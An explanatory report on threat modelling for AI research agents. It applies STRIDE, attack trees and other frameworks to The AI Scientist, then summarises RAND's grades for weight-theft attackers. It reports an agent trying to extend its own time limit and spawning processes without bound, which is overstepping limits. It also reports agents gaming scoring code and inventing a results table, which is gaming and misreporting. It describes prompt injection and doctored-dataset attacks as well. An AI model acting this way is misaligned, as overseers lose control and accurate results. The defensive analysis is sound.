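# Threat Modelling for AI-Driven Research Systems

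## Threat models and the parts of an AI-driven research system

An AI-driven research system is software in which AI agents do much of the work of research, including reading literature, forming hypotheses, writing and running code, and recording results. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a code interpreter or a browser. Some systems cover a single stage, such as reviewing manuscripts. Others cover the whole process from a first idea to a finished paper, and the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) puts The AI Scientist and its successor in that group.

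AI-driven research systems hold data, results and computing accounts that someone might steal, corrupt or block, and the agents inside them can also do damage. A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, from whom, against which attacks, and in what order of priority. Threat modelling comes from software security, where engineers at Microsoft did much of the early work from about 1999.

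### The four questions

Between 2006 and 2014, Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, developed the four questions that practitioners now commonly use in threat modelling. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why each question is worded as it is.

A team answers "What are we working on?" with a picture of the system, often a diagram of which parts send data to which, though a whiteboard sketch is enough. Shostack avoids the variant "What are we building?" because it can lead a team to analyse everything it has ever built instead of the part it can still change easily.

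The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately plain, so people can answer it without specialist knowledge. Specialists also have structured aids for answering it, such as STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types.

There are four kinds of answer to the question "What are we going to do about it?": reduce the risk, remove it, accept it, or transfer it. For example, a laboratory worried about a sensitive dataset could restrict access to it, keep it away from the agents altogether, accept the risk, or buy insurance.

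The last question, "Did we do a good job?", appears with the wording "a good enough job" in the *What is threat modeling?* section of the Threat Modeling Manifesto, which Shostack and fourteen other practitioners wrote. Shostack prefers the older wording for the long run, because "good enough" is hard to define, and a team should also check over the years whether outside testers find fewer and milder problems. The long view seems to fit research agents better, because a new model can give an agent abilities it lacked when the team drew its diagram.

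The Manifesto also warns against focusing too much on adversaries, assets or techniques. A list of assets is a good starting point for answering the second question, but it can miss faults that arise between parts of the system, so the threat model needs to describe the parts too.

### The basic terms

An asset is anything whose theft, corruption or loss would harm its owner or others, such as an unpublished proof or the password to the cluster that checked it.

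A threat actor is a person, organisation or AI agent that could cause the harm, with or without intent. It could be a rival group that wants the proof or an agent that overwrites it by mistake. Older definitions are narrower. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an attacker as a party "who acts with malicious intent", which excludes the mistaken agent. Some security communities also use "threat" to mean the actor, as Shostack + Associates note in *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, but here it means the harmful event.

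An attack vector is one technique an actor uses to get closer to an asset. In prompt injection, for example, someone places text in a paper or web page so that a model reading it follows the text as an instruction. Real operations usually chain several vectors. An intruder might trick a student into giving up a password, log in to the cluster, and only then look for the proof.

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that the operator trusts to different degrees. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, lists boundaries where outside content enters a model's context (the text the model is working from), where an agent passes data or commands to a tool, and where one agent passes them to another. A dataset that an agent downloads from a public repository crosses a trust boundary, because anyone could have uploaded it.

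Security people then ask which property of an asset an attack would damage. The U.S. Code (2011) has definitions of all three:

- **Confidentiality** means that only authorised people can see the asset. A draft patent application loses it when a competitor reads the draft.
- **Integrity** means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed the asset. A table of measurements loses it when someone edits the numbers.
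- **Availability** means that authorised people can reach and use the asset in time. A cluster loses it when a stranger's jobs fill the queue.

Integrity deserves more attention in research than the usual focus on stolen data gives it. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) placed doctored datasets where three commercial agents could find them during ordinary research tasks. In 49.56% of 450 runs, the final write-up included the false finding without a caveat, and the agents flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs. The attack requires only a doctored dataset with a misleading description, with no prompt injection or access to the agent.

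### The parts of a research system

A system that Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) describe in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* shows most of the parts at work. At University College Dublin they gave one language model every research role in a project to design an image-recognition network. Over about ten weeks the agent tested roughly one hundred hypotheses and used some 2,400 GPU-hours. (A GPU is the kind of processor on which most AI models train and run.)

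Literature intake searches for and fetches outside material. The Dublin agent could query preprint servers, code repositories and a hub of models and datasets, but only from the second phase of the project. A research agent is more exposed to hostile documents than a chatbot, which might read one occasionally, because *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) notes that for a research agent "the corpus is the input".

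The planning model decides what to try next. It may run on the operator's own machines or on those of an AI company. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) marks a separate trust boundary here, because what an agent has already read determines what it searches for next. A misleading page can therefore redirect the whole inquiry as well as put a false sentence in the report.

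An AI-driven research system runs code that its model writes. In *SoK*, a review of agents' weak points, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking before it runs. Many operators confine the programs to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to anything outside it.

The experiment tracker records what each run did. In Dublin, it held the training measurements, and alongside it the agent kept a research log of each hypothesis's motivation, change, budget and outcome. The agent had to read this log at the start of every session, so a false entry could have misled the agent in its later work, as well as any humans who used the log as a record of past work.

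The results store holds the code, findings, manuscripts and trained models that the system has produced. In Dublin this was a version-control repository, which keeps every accepted change in order. If an experiment beat the best design so far, the agent committed the change. Otherwise it reverted the code and left only the log entry.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let one part act on another. Many diagrams have no separate box for them because they are held in configuration files and open sessions throughout the system.

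The compute cluster runs the experiments, usually behind a scheduler that queues jobs from many users. In some systems, software manages the queue with no human involved. In *AlphaLab* (2026), for example, an ordinary program with no AI model writes and submits the job scripts and assigns each freed GPU to the next task, day and night.

The amount of human review varies widely between systems. In Dublin, humans intervened nine times in ten weeks, including the first brief and the decision to stop, and left every choice of hypothesis and every interpretation of results to the agent. A corrupted experiment could therefore shape many later ones before anyone checked it. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a scientist can question the full research trace with a second agent's help before picking each new hypothesis, though the system also has an autonomous mode.

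### What there is to protect

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) sorts the assets of machine-learning systems into five layers, from keys and datasets up to racks and routers. A shorter list organised by consequences is more useful for a research system. The ratings are judgements about the typical case, and a laboratory could reasonably change some of them.

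| Asset | Where it sits | Property that matters most | Can the owner undo a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | Servers that train or run the model | Confidentiality | No. A stolen copy keeps working |
| Research know-how | Code, internal documents, staff | Confidentiality | No |
| Generated results | Results store, drafts, agents' working files | Integrity; before publication also confidentiality | A false result, yes, if someone notices. A leak, no |
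| Compute | Own cluster or cloud account | Availability | Partly. Access returns, spent hours do not |
| Credentials | Configuration files, open sessions | Confidentiality | Partly. The owner can cancel a key, but not what a thief did with it |
| Logs | Experiment tracker, research log, agent transcripts | Integrity | Only from a copy out of the intruder's reach |
| Evaluation answer keys | Scoring server or test files | Confidentiality | No. The owner needs a new test |
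| Unpublished input data | Shared storage, collaborators' machines | Confidentiality | A leak, no. Damage, yes, from a backup |

The last column mostly follows from the third. An owner can restore a corrupted file from a clean copy if someone discovers the corruption, but nobody can recall a copied secret. Compute is the easiest asset to price. *Athanor* (2026) puts the total cost of a four-day campaign of agent research at about $11,800. Of this, about $10,800 was for 3,086 GPU-hours, valued at rental prices, and the other 9% was for the agents' use of their language model.

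The bottom four rows are the ones that teams tend to leave out.

Credentials can be easy to overlook. *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) describes an agent that works on university clusters from a researcher's laptop. The researcher logs in once with a password and a second factor, and the agent's tools reuse the open connection for up to eight hours. While it is open, the connection is itself a credential that carries all of the researcher's ordinary rights.

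Logs need protection because they contain research material and serve as evidence of what happened. They may hold prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and intermediate outputs, according to *AutoResearch AI* (2026), so a thief who copies them may get much of the research. As evidence, they are only as reliable as their separation from the people or agents they describe. According to *XScientist* (2026), an operator who controls the source code, data, records and trust settings can fabricate a consistent history and recompute the digital fingerprints that should expose the change. An outside verifier's statement can tie a record to its exact contents, but it cannot fix a badly designed study.

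Answer keys are the correct solutions or scoring programs that the system uses to measure success. An agent that can read the key can score well without solving the problem, and one that can edit the scoring program can make any result pass. Liu and colleagues therefore want the evaluator to keep the criteria outside the workspace that the agent can edit.

Unpublished input data includes patient records, unreleased measurements and manuscripts from colleagues. A system can use such data without showing it to the language model. In the company pipeline described in *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), agents launch training jobs that read production data through read-only paths, while the company keeps its members' data out of the agents' context. Search queries are a less obvious leak because, as Luo and colleagues point out, search providers and network observers can see them.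 A competitor would learn a good deal from a week of queries about one compound.

### How the list changes with the operator

No organisation has to defend every row equally. No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a chapter of a security handbook, contrasts a small start-up that builds on another company's model with a multinational that sells AI products to demanding clients. For research systems, three types of operator are worth distinguishing.

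A university group typically calls a hosted model, so it has no model weights to lose. It must protect its cluster accounts, unpublished data, results and API key, the secret string that identifies a paying customer to the AI company. Anyone who steals the key can run up the group's bill. Liu and colleagues at NC State and Duke built a system of this type. Their hosted model holds no credentials and only proposes actions, which tools on a laptop then execute.

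This is less safe than it sounds, because the agent program on the laptop keeps ordinary shell access under the researcher's account, so a bad command can reach whatever the researcher can reach. Liu and colleagues built a checker for job requests. In a test, it rejected 29 of 30 deliberate violations and held the last for approval, but it also refused 3 of 14 legitimate requests. Its use is optional, and in all four of their recorded research cases the jobs went through ordinary scheduler commands instead. The provider also receives the task description and the tools' outputs, so the group's confidentiality depends partly on a company it does not control.

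A company that hosts its own fine-tuned model, one it has trained further on its own data, is responsible for protecting the weights and the servers that run them. Stolen weights may expose memorised training data as well as the model's abilities, and Foundjem and colleagues count such leakage among the threats they found. The company often serves customers on the same hardware. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle*, experiments run on idle GPUs in production clusters and release them when demand rises. Quotas protect the customers' service, and storage outside the agent protects the experiment's history. Real firms do not always fit one type. The company in that paper trains models in-house but runs its research agents through Copilot, an outside product.

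Every row of the table applies to a frontier developer, which trains the most capable models, and the first two rows probably matter most. Its weights and methods may exist nowhere else, which makes it a natural target for the strongest attackers on the five-grade scale from RAND, a US research organisation. It also supplies models to others, so if someone tampers with its model, the university group and any company that builds on that model inherit the problem through no fault of their own.

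### Who or what could do the harm

An outsider has no authorised access to the system. Some outsiders attack it directly, while others only publish content that an agent will read. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat these indirect attackers as a separate class because the agent's user may fetch the harmful content unknowingly. Luo and colleagues also distinguish outsiders by ability. Publishing a page is easy, editing a popular page gives the attacker its place in the search rankings, and controlling the search results themselves is a stronger ability still.

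An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as a student with a cluster account or an engineer who can change the agents' instructions. Here again, the harm can be accidental, as when someone pastes a key into a shared notebook, or deliberate, as when someone switches off logging before copying files.

A supplier provides a part that the operator did not make, such as a model, a software package, a search service or rented processors. The supplier may be hostile, or an attacker may have compromised it. Researchers have done little work on this class of threat for agents that search the web. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and found none that tested an attacker in control of the search interfaces, crawlers or tool servers.

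Threat modellers disagree about whether to count the agent itself as an adversary. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list five kinds of adversary, all of them people or services that people control, and they list the agent's good behaviour as an asset. One reason to leave the agent out is that nobody can deter or prosecute a program, and calling it an actor may draw attention away from whoever set it up. But an agent can cause harm without any human attacker, and it is already inside the system with working credentials. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) links the danger to what such agents control, which can include processors, data and money.

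An agent may cause harm by mistake. The Dublin agent kept checking the job queue itself until the researchers rewrote its brief. That was a nuisance, but the same kind of fault in an agent with a cloud account can run up a large bill.

An AI agent may do harm because someone has manipulated it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a scenario in which a coding assistant downloads a software project whose description file contains an instruction to fetch and run a malicious program. The outsider who wrote the instruction intended the harm, but how far the damage spreads depends on the agent's permissions, so the threat model still needs a separate entry for the agent.

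An agent may also do harm in pursuit of its task. *AIM* (2026), a system for managing research ideas, uses fixed scoring programs and an auditing component because research agents may exploit the program that scores them. Liu and colleagues say operators should forbid shortcuts such as dropping required calculations, loosening an error tolerance, and leaving failed outputs out of the report. A stronger password would not prevent these shortcuts because the agent already has permission to edit the code. The operator has to decide separately which edits are a legitimate part of the task.

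## The AI Scientist: software-security frameworks applied to one pipeline

The AI Scientist is a pipeline of AI models that turns a broad research topic into a finished machine-learning paper. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. In 2024 the team saw it try to extend a time limit they had set for its experiments. Its papers and code are public, so an outsider can diagram its parts, apply standard software-security frameworks to them, and see where those frameworks fail.

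### From an idea to a manuscript

In the version that *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes, a person supplies a template, which is a small working experiment such as training a miniature language model on Shakespeare. A language model proposes changes to the template and searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, to discard ideas that others have already published. A coding assistant called Aider edits the template, the system runs the edited code, and the errors and measurements go back to the model. The system then writes a paper, and a language model reviews it. A run of about fifty ideas took around 12 hours on eight GPUs, and each paper cost about $10 to $15. The team generated hundreds of papers in about a week, far more than a small group could check line by line.

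Version 2, from 2025, writes its own starting code, so it needs no template. It explores many variants of an experiment in parallel and builds on the most promising ones. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the latest account and covers both versions. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three generated manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. The team judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit them.

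Version 2's setup matters more for a threat model than its score. OpenAI models propose ideas, criticise code and check plots, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the experiment code. The system can search Hugging Face, a public hub of models and datasets, and write code to load what it finds. It runs generated code immediately and allows each experiment up to an hour. Two outside companies therefore receive unpublished work, and a stranger who uploads a dataset to Hugging Face may be supplying an input.

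Unless the operator confines it, the generated code has the same access as the account that starts it, including to files, keys and the network. The README for Sakana AI's *AI Scientist* warns that the code may use dangerous packages, access the web and start extra processes. It tells users to restrict web access and run the system in a container, a common kind of sandbox, which leaves confinement to them. *Hephaestus* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist line as suited to stable computational settings, not ones with adversaries, which helps explain the design.

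### The edited time limit

The 2024 version had "minimal direct sandboxing", and *The AI Scientist* reports several surprises. In one run, the generated code relaunched itself and kept starting new Python processes until someone stepped in. In another, it saved a copy of the model at every training step, using nearly a terabyte of storage. The system also occasionally imported unfamiliar libraries. When experiments ran over the time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

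Accounts of the time-limit edit differ. In its 2024 announcement, Sakana AI described the system as modifying and launching "its own execution script", which suggests that it rewrote its own controls. But Chris Lu, the lead author, told the news site The Stack that the prompts never mentioned the two-hour limit and that the attempts to extend it failed. They would fail if a separate program enforced the limit and the agent could change only the experiment file. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) places the episode in a "controlled sandbox", which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 wording. The 2024 wording probably deserves more weight, since the team wrote it soon after the event and it reflects poorly on them.

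On the milder reading, which seems more likely, the model treated a timeout as another error to fix because nothing in its instructions marked the limit as a rule.

The episode still belongs in a threat model because a successful edit, whatever the reason for it, would have used compute the operator had not granted.

### Data flow and trust boundaries

On a diagram, the pipeline's experiments form a loop. The operator gives a topic to a planning model, which sends queries to Semantic Scholar and Hugging Face and receives records back. The plan goes to a coding model, which writes code for a Python interpreter to run. The interpreter loads datasets and packages, uses the GPUs, and writes measurements and plots to a results store. A model summarises these results in an experiment journal and reads the journal before planning the next experiment. After the last round, a model writes a manuscript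 from the journal and plots, and the Automated Reviewer, also a language model, scores it.

Data or commands cross a trust boundary at five points:

- Abstracts and dataset descriptions enter a model's context, and strangers wrote them.
- Ideas, results and drafts go out to the model companies, and text and code come back.
- A model's reply enters the interpreter, where text becomes a running program.
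- A running experiment asks the machine around it for files, processor time and network access.
- A finished manuscript goes to the Automated Reviewer and then to people.

The journal needs a boundary around it because it can carry text from a downloaded dataset back into a model's context several experiments later. Many diagrams would show none because the file sits on the operator's machines, even though the hosted models receive its contents.

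### STRIDE, element by element

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg set out STRIDE, a list of six types of security threat, at Microsoft in 1999. Spoofing means posing as someone or something else, and tampering means making an improper change. Repudiation means denying an action when no record can prove it. Information disclosure means leaking information, and denial of service means making part of a system unusable. Elevation of privilege means gaining rights that the operator did not grant.

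An analyst takes each element of the diagram in turn. By convention, a running process can be subject to all six threats. Stores and data flows mainly face tampering, disclosure and denial of service, though a store of logs can also face repudiation. The usual concerns for people and outside services are spoofing and repudiation. The following table applies this method to the AI Scientist, with the affected asset in brackets.

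| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | An intruder logs in as the operator (credentials) | – | The operator denies approving a run (logs) | – | – | – |
| Literature, dataset and package sources | A hostile package imitates a trusted one (credentials) | – | An uploader swaps a dataset and leaves no trace (generated results) | – | – | – |
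| Traffic to model companies | – | An intermediary alters the returned code (generated results) | – | An intruder at the company reads a draft (generated results) | Rate limits leave reserved GPUs idle (compute) | – |
| Planning and coding models | A dataset description passes for the operator's instruction (generated results) | A false journal entry redirects the plan (generated results) | Nobody can tell whether a model or a person made an edit (logs) | A model copies a key into a prompt (credentials) | Endless debugging uses up the budget (compute) | Generated code uses rights the task does not need (credentials) |
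| Interpreter | A script saves its output under another run's name (generated results) | A script changes the scoring program (evaluation answer keys) | A script erases its own log (logs) | A package sends private data out (unpublished input data) | A script keeps relaunching itself (compute) | A script leaves its folder and reads the whole account (credentials) |
| Journal, code and results store | – | Someone edits a measurement (generated results) | Someone rewrites the history (logs) | A shared folder exposes a draft (generated results) | Saved model copies fill the disk (generated results) | – |
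| Automated Reviewer | A planted draft poses as the pipeline's own (generated results) | Hidden text in a manuscript raises its score (generated results) | No record shows which model gave a score (logs) | A review request sends the draft to another company (generated results) | A flood of drafts uses up the budget (compute) | A high score triggers submission without approval (generated results) |

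The table omits model weights because this pipeline's operator doesn't hold the weights of the hosted models. Two cells, the script that relaunches itself and the growing disk usage, describe events from 2024.

The reviewer in the bottom row is easy to overlook as a target because it looks like quality control. It would be a weak filter for submissions. Lu and colleagues report that its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, is comparable with that of human reviewers. But on papers from 2025, it accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected. The corresponding figure for human reviewers, from an earlier experiment on other papers, was 17%. A laboratory that submitted papers automatically based on the reviewer's score would release a good deal of poor work even without an attacker.

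The time-limit edit resembles both tampering, because it changed code, and elevation of privilege, because it would have given the agent more processor time. But the agent had permission to edit experiment code, so the operator can classify the edit under STRIDE only after deciding which edits to allow.

### An attack tree for a leaked result

An attack tree starts from one harm and works backwards to the ways it could come about. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, popularised the method in 1999. Under an OR, any one branch is enough to cause the harm. Under an AND, every condition has to hold. Here is a tree for the AI Scientist:

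- **An unpublished result is disclosed (OR)**
  - Someone copies it from storage (AND)
    - They can get into the store (OR: a stolen credential, an insider's own access, a faulty permission)
    - They can find the result among the files
  - It escapes from an outside service (AND)
    - Prompts, drafts or search queries contain it
    - The service exposes them (OR: a break-in, misuse by staff, a configuration error)
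  - Generated code sends it out (AND)
    - Harmful code enters an experiment (OR: outside text steers the model, a package is hostile, the model makes a mistake)
    - The code can read the result
    - The code can reach the network
  - The laboratory releases it too early (OR)
    - A person puts it in a public repository
    - An automated step submits it without approval

The defender can stop an attack on an AND branch by blocking any one of its conditions. Cutting off the network while experiments run blocks the route through generated code, even if harmful code gets in, but it doesn't protect against a stolen credential or a premature submission. With hosted models, one condition on the outside-service branch always holds because the prompts include the drafts. Running a model locally would close most of that branch, though the system would still send out search queries.

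People sometimes put probabilities on the branches, which can mislead. Suppose each of the three conditions for generated code has a one-in-ten chance. Multiplying them gives one in a thousand, which is correct only if the conditions are independent. They aren't independent on an unconfined machine, because a hostile package that gets in can usually also read files and use the network. The combined chance would then be close to one in ten, about a hundred times higher.

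Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a related diagram that runs forwards, from content an attacker controls to the unsafe action, and marks the steps that a defence could block. It suits a team that already knows its entry points, while the tree is better for a team that knows which loss it fears most.

### What ATLAS, OWASP and MAESTRO add

Tables and trees contain only the attacks that their makers think of, so teams also consult catalogues. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems that includes real case studies. As No Starch Press explains, ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as reconnaissance, initial access, persistence and exfiltration (getting data out). A team studying the AI Scientist can use ATLAS to see the order in which an attack might unfold, and to look up how someone carried out an attack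 similar to one on its tree.

The handbook suggests ATLAS for systems without agents, but some ATLAS entries also apply to agents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to self-replicating prompts, in which planted text makes a model copy that text into its own output. In the AI Scientist, such text could persist in the journal from one experiment to the next. ATLAS is less useful for the unexpected events of 2024, because it catalogues what adversaries do and those events involved no adversary.

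OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes short ranked lists of common risks. Its 2025 list for language-model applications starts with prompt injection and ends with unbounded consumption, meaning uncontrolled use of computing resources or money. The relaunching script is a fair example of unbounded consumption. A separate OWASP list for agentic applications, from December 2025, includes hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. A false journal entry fits the last category well. The lists give a team shared names for risks and an initial ranking, though the ranking reflects applications in general rather than research pipelines.

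MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides a system of agents into seven layers. Most of the AI Scientist maps onto them easily:

| MAESTRO layer | In the AI Scientist |
|---|---|
| Foundation model | The hosted language models |
| Data operations | Literature records, datasets, journal |
| Agent frameworks | The program that plans and branches experiments |
| Deployment infrastructure | Interpreter, GPUs, network |
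| Evaluation and observability | Automated Reviewer, run logs |
| Security and compliance | Access rules, ethics approval, labels on generated papers |
| Agent ecosystem | Conferences, human reviewers, outside services |

MAESTRO adds attention to failures that pass between layers. For example, a misleading dataset enters through data operations, changes the plan, produces a wrong measurement and may still earn a good score from the Automated Reviewer. The STRIDE table splits that chain across several rows. No Starch Press describes how OWASP researchers applied MAESTRO to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. They prioritised threats that crossed layers, and also found rogue servers posing as legitimate ones and logs that someone could manipulate. A university group running one pipeline may not need as much structure as seven layers, but following one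 bad input through all of them takes little time.

### From a listed threat to a control

A named threat is useful only if it leads to a decision. A RAND table links controls for model weights to OWASP threats and gives a reason for each link. For model poisoning, in which someone alters a model so that it misbehaves, the table lists checking the weights with digital signatures and hashes (short fingerprints that change if the file changes), because these reveal unauthorised modification.

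The control applies to the AI Scientist when the operator runs a downloaded model, as the 2024 system could with DeepSeek Coder and Llama 3.1. The operator compares the file's hash with the one the publisher lists. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since the publisher hashed it, but not that the publisher trained the model on clean data.

Other links are less convincing. RAND lists regular backups as a control against model theft, but backups protect against loss and corruption, and each one gives a thief another copy to take. A team should check that a suggested control breaks a branch of its own tree before adopting it. For ordinary accounts and networks, the team can use a general catalogue such as NIST SP 800-53, the US government's list of security controls.

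OWASP changed its list between editions, so the same label can refer to different threats. In RAND's table, LLM10 means model theft, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for unbounded consumption. Someone who looked up RAND's label in the newer list might set a spending limit and leave the weights exposed. Writing the threat's name and the edition beside the number avoids this problem.

### Whether the frameworks fit AI systems

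STRIDE works best when an engineer can say what each component does. Ordinary programs mostly behave the same way until someone changes the code, but a language model can write different code in response to the same prompt, and its provider can replace it with a new version. Lu and colleagues found that the pipeline's papers improved with newer models, so a STRIDE analysis done with one model may not hold for the next.

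STRIDE also relies on a separation between data and commands. Database software can accept a search term as data only, so a term that looks like a command is not executed. A language model receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's document as one stream of text, with no equally firm separation. The agent can therefore treat a sentence in a dataset description as an instruction from the operator, change its plan and use its access rights to carry out that instruction. An analyst would have to list that one event under spoofing, tampering and elevation of privilege.

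Defenders of the older methods reply, with good reason, that analysts can treat the model as an untrusted component. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The analyst then only has to establish what the rest of the system lets the model do, rather than predict its behaviour. STRIDE handles the rest of the system well, because it consists of containers, permissions and credential stores.

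Newer systems follow this approach. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a pipeline that runs each experiment in a fresh container, with limits on memory and time. By default, it allows network access while it installs packages and fetches data, then cuts the connection before the experiment starts. It also rejects code that uses the common commands for launching other programs, which would probably have stopped the 2024 script that relaunched itself. Its listed limits do not include disk space, so saved model copies might still fill a drive. The pipeline could also download a hostile package or doctored dataset while the network is open.

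*Infinity Machine* (2026) goes further with an agent that can modify parts of its own software. A protected core program keeps credentials, private test data and scoring code out of the agent's container. It rejects even a one-byte change to its own files and scores each solution independently instead of relying on the agent's report of what it ran. It also stops an agent that reaches its spending limit and holds suspiciously large improvements for human review. An agent could therefore edit a time limit in its own experiment file without affecting the limits the core program enforces.

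These protections work only if every route out passes through them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of IronClaw, an agent system that confines tools when it calls them directly but not when it reaches them through a Model Context Protocol server. A team that drew the sandbox as a single box in its diagram would miss this difference.

Confinement can also block useful edits. In 2024 the team forgot to create an output folder for one template, and *The AI Scientist* notes that every successful run found and fixed the error. A stricter system might have prevented that repair along with the harmful edits.

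The larger gap concerns the results. An operator can distrust a model's code and still depend on its judgement about what to test and what the measurements mean. *The AI Scientist* reports that the system sometimes implemented an idea incorrectly, compared two numbers wrongly, or invented a table of results for experiments it had not run. Even a perfect sandbox would not prevent these failures, because they can occur through permitted actions alone.

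Separate scoring, as in *Infinity Machine*, helps when a task has a hidden correct answer or a reliable measure of success, but open research questions often have neither. Rerunning the stored code in a clean environment would expose an invented table, but if the dataset is false, the rerun will reproduce the false finding.

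## Model weights: RAND's threat model and the security levels built on it

A group that runs The AI Scientist on hosted models doesn't hold the model weights, but the companies that supply those models do. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) assessed who might steal a frontier model's weights, how they might do it, and how much security it would take to stop them. Two later standards, one for defending against organised crime and the other for defending against the strongest states, build on RAND's levels of attacker capability and security.

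### Why RAND chose the weights

Training a leading model takes technique and large amounts of data and processor time. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights skips all of that. They still need hardware to run the model and its architecture, which they might infer from the weights. With these, they can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

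Weights are also easier to defend than most related assets. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and any of them can memorize it. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and few jobs require reading the whole file, so a company can let staff use the model through interfaces that make copying hard.

RAND therefore limited the study to theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It left out tampering, loss of access, misuse by customers, and theft of research know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a parallel set of levels for know-how. A laboratory that used the 2024 study as its whole threat model would not account for falsified results.

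The evidence came from published sources and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others included government security personnel, industry specialists and two experts on insider threats.

### Thirty-eight attack vectors

RAND included an attack vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that were not public. The resulting list has 38 vectors in nine categories.

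| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Social engineering, or tricking people into giving access |
| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in its encryption |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data |
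| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading secrets from a machine's radio emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a malicious device |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising software that the company builds on |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Only five of the 38 attack vectors are specific to AI, so protecting weights consists in large part of doing ordinary security thoroughly. Some ordinary attacks are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

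Two of the AI-specific vectors are easy to confuse. In model extraction, an attacker reconstructs the model's weights by studying its responses. In distillation, the attacker trains a different model on the original's outputs, producing similar abilities in new weights. The difference matters for defence because an attacker can distil a model as a paying customer, without entering the company's network.

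### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades operations by their operational capacity, which combines staff, time, money and existing access. The definitions, as RAND gives them, are upper limits:

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist, or an untargeted attack |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hacker |
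| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicate, industrial spies, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Standard operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation by a leading state |

RAND grades each operation rather than the organisation behind it, so the same organisation can appear in several rows. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that such states run only a handful at OC5. For scale, it cites a newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. To work out the grade it faces, a laboratory therefore has to identify the hostile country and judge how badly that country wants its model.

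OC3 awkwardly combines insiders with crime syndicates. An insider may have little money or hacking skill but can already reach sensitive systems, while a syndicate has the skill but starts outside. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar level of investment, though it acknowledges that the specific measures only partly overlap.

The scale has no separate category for AI agents. A research agent with a company login has roughly an insider's access, which suggests OC3, but an outsider would try to steer it with planted text rather than a bribe. Agents also make the staffing figures less reliable, because a small group that can hand much of its hacking to capable agents may do work that took ten professionals in 2024.

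### How to read the feasibility scores

RAND scored all 38 vectors for each grade from 1 to 5. Each score stands for a band of 20 percentage points: 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. Here are seven of the rows:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
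| Machine-learning supply-chain compromise | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Additional, less secure copies of data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks (such as reading emissions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
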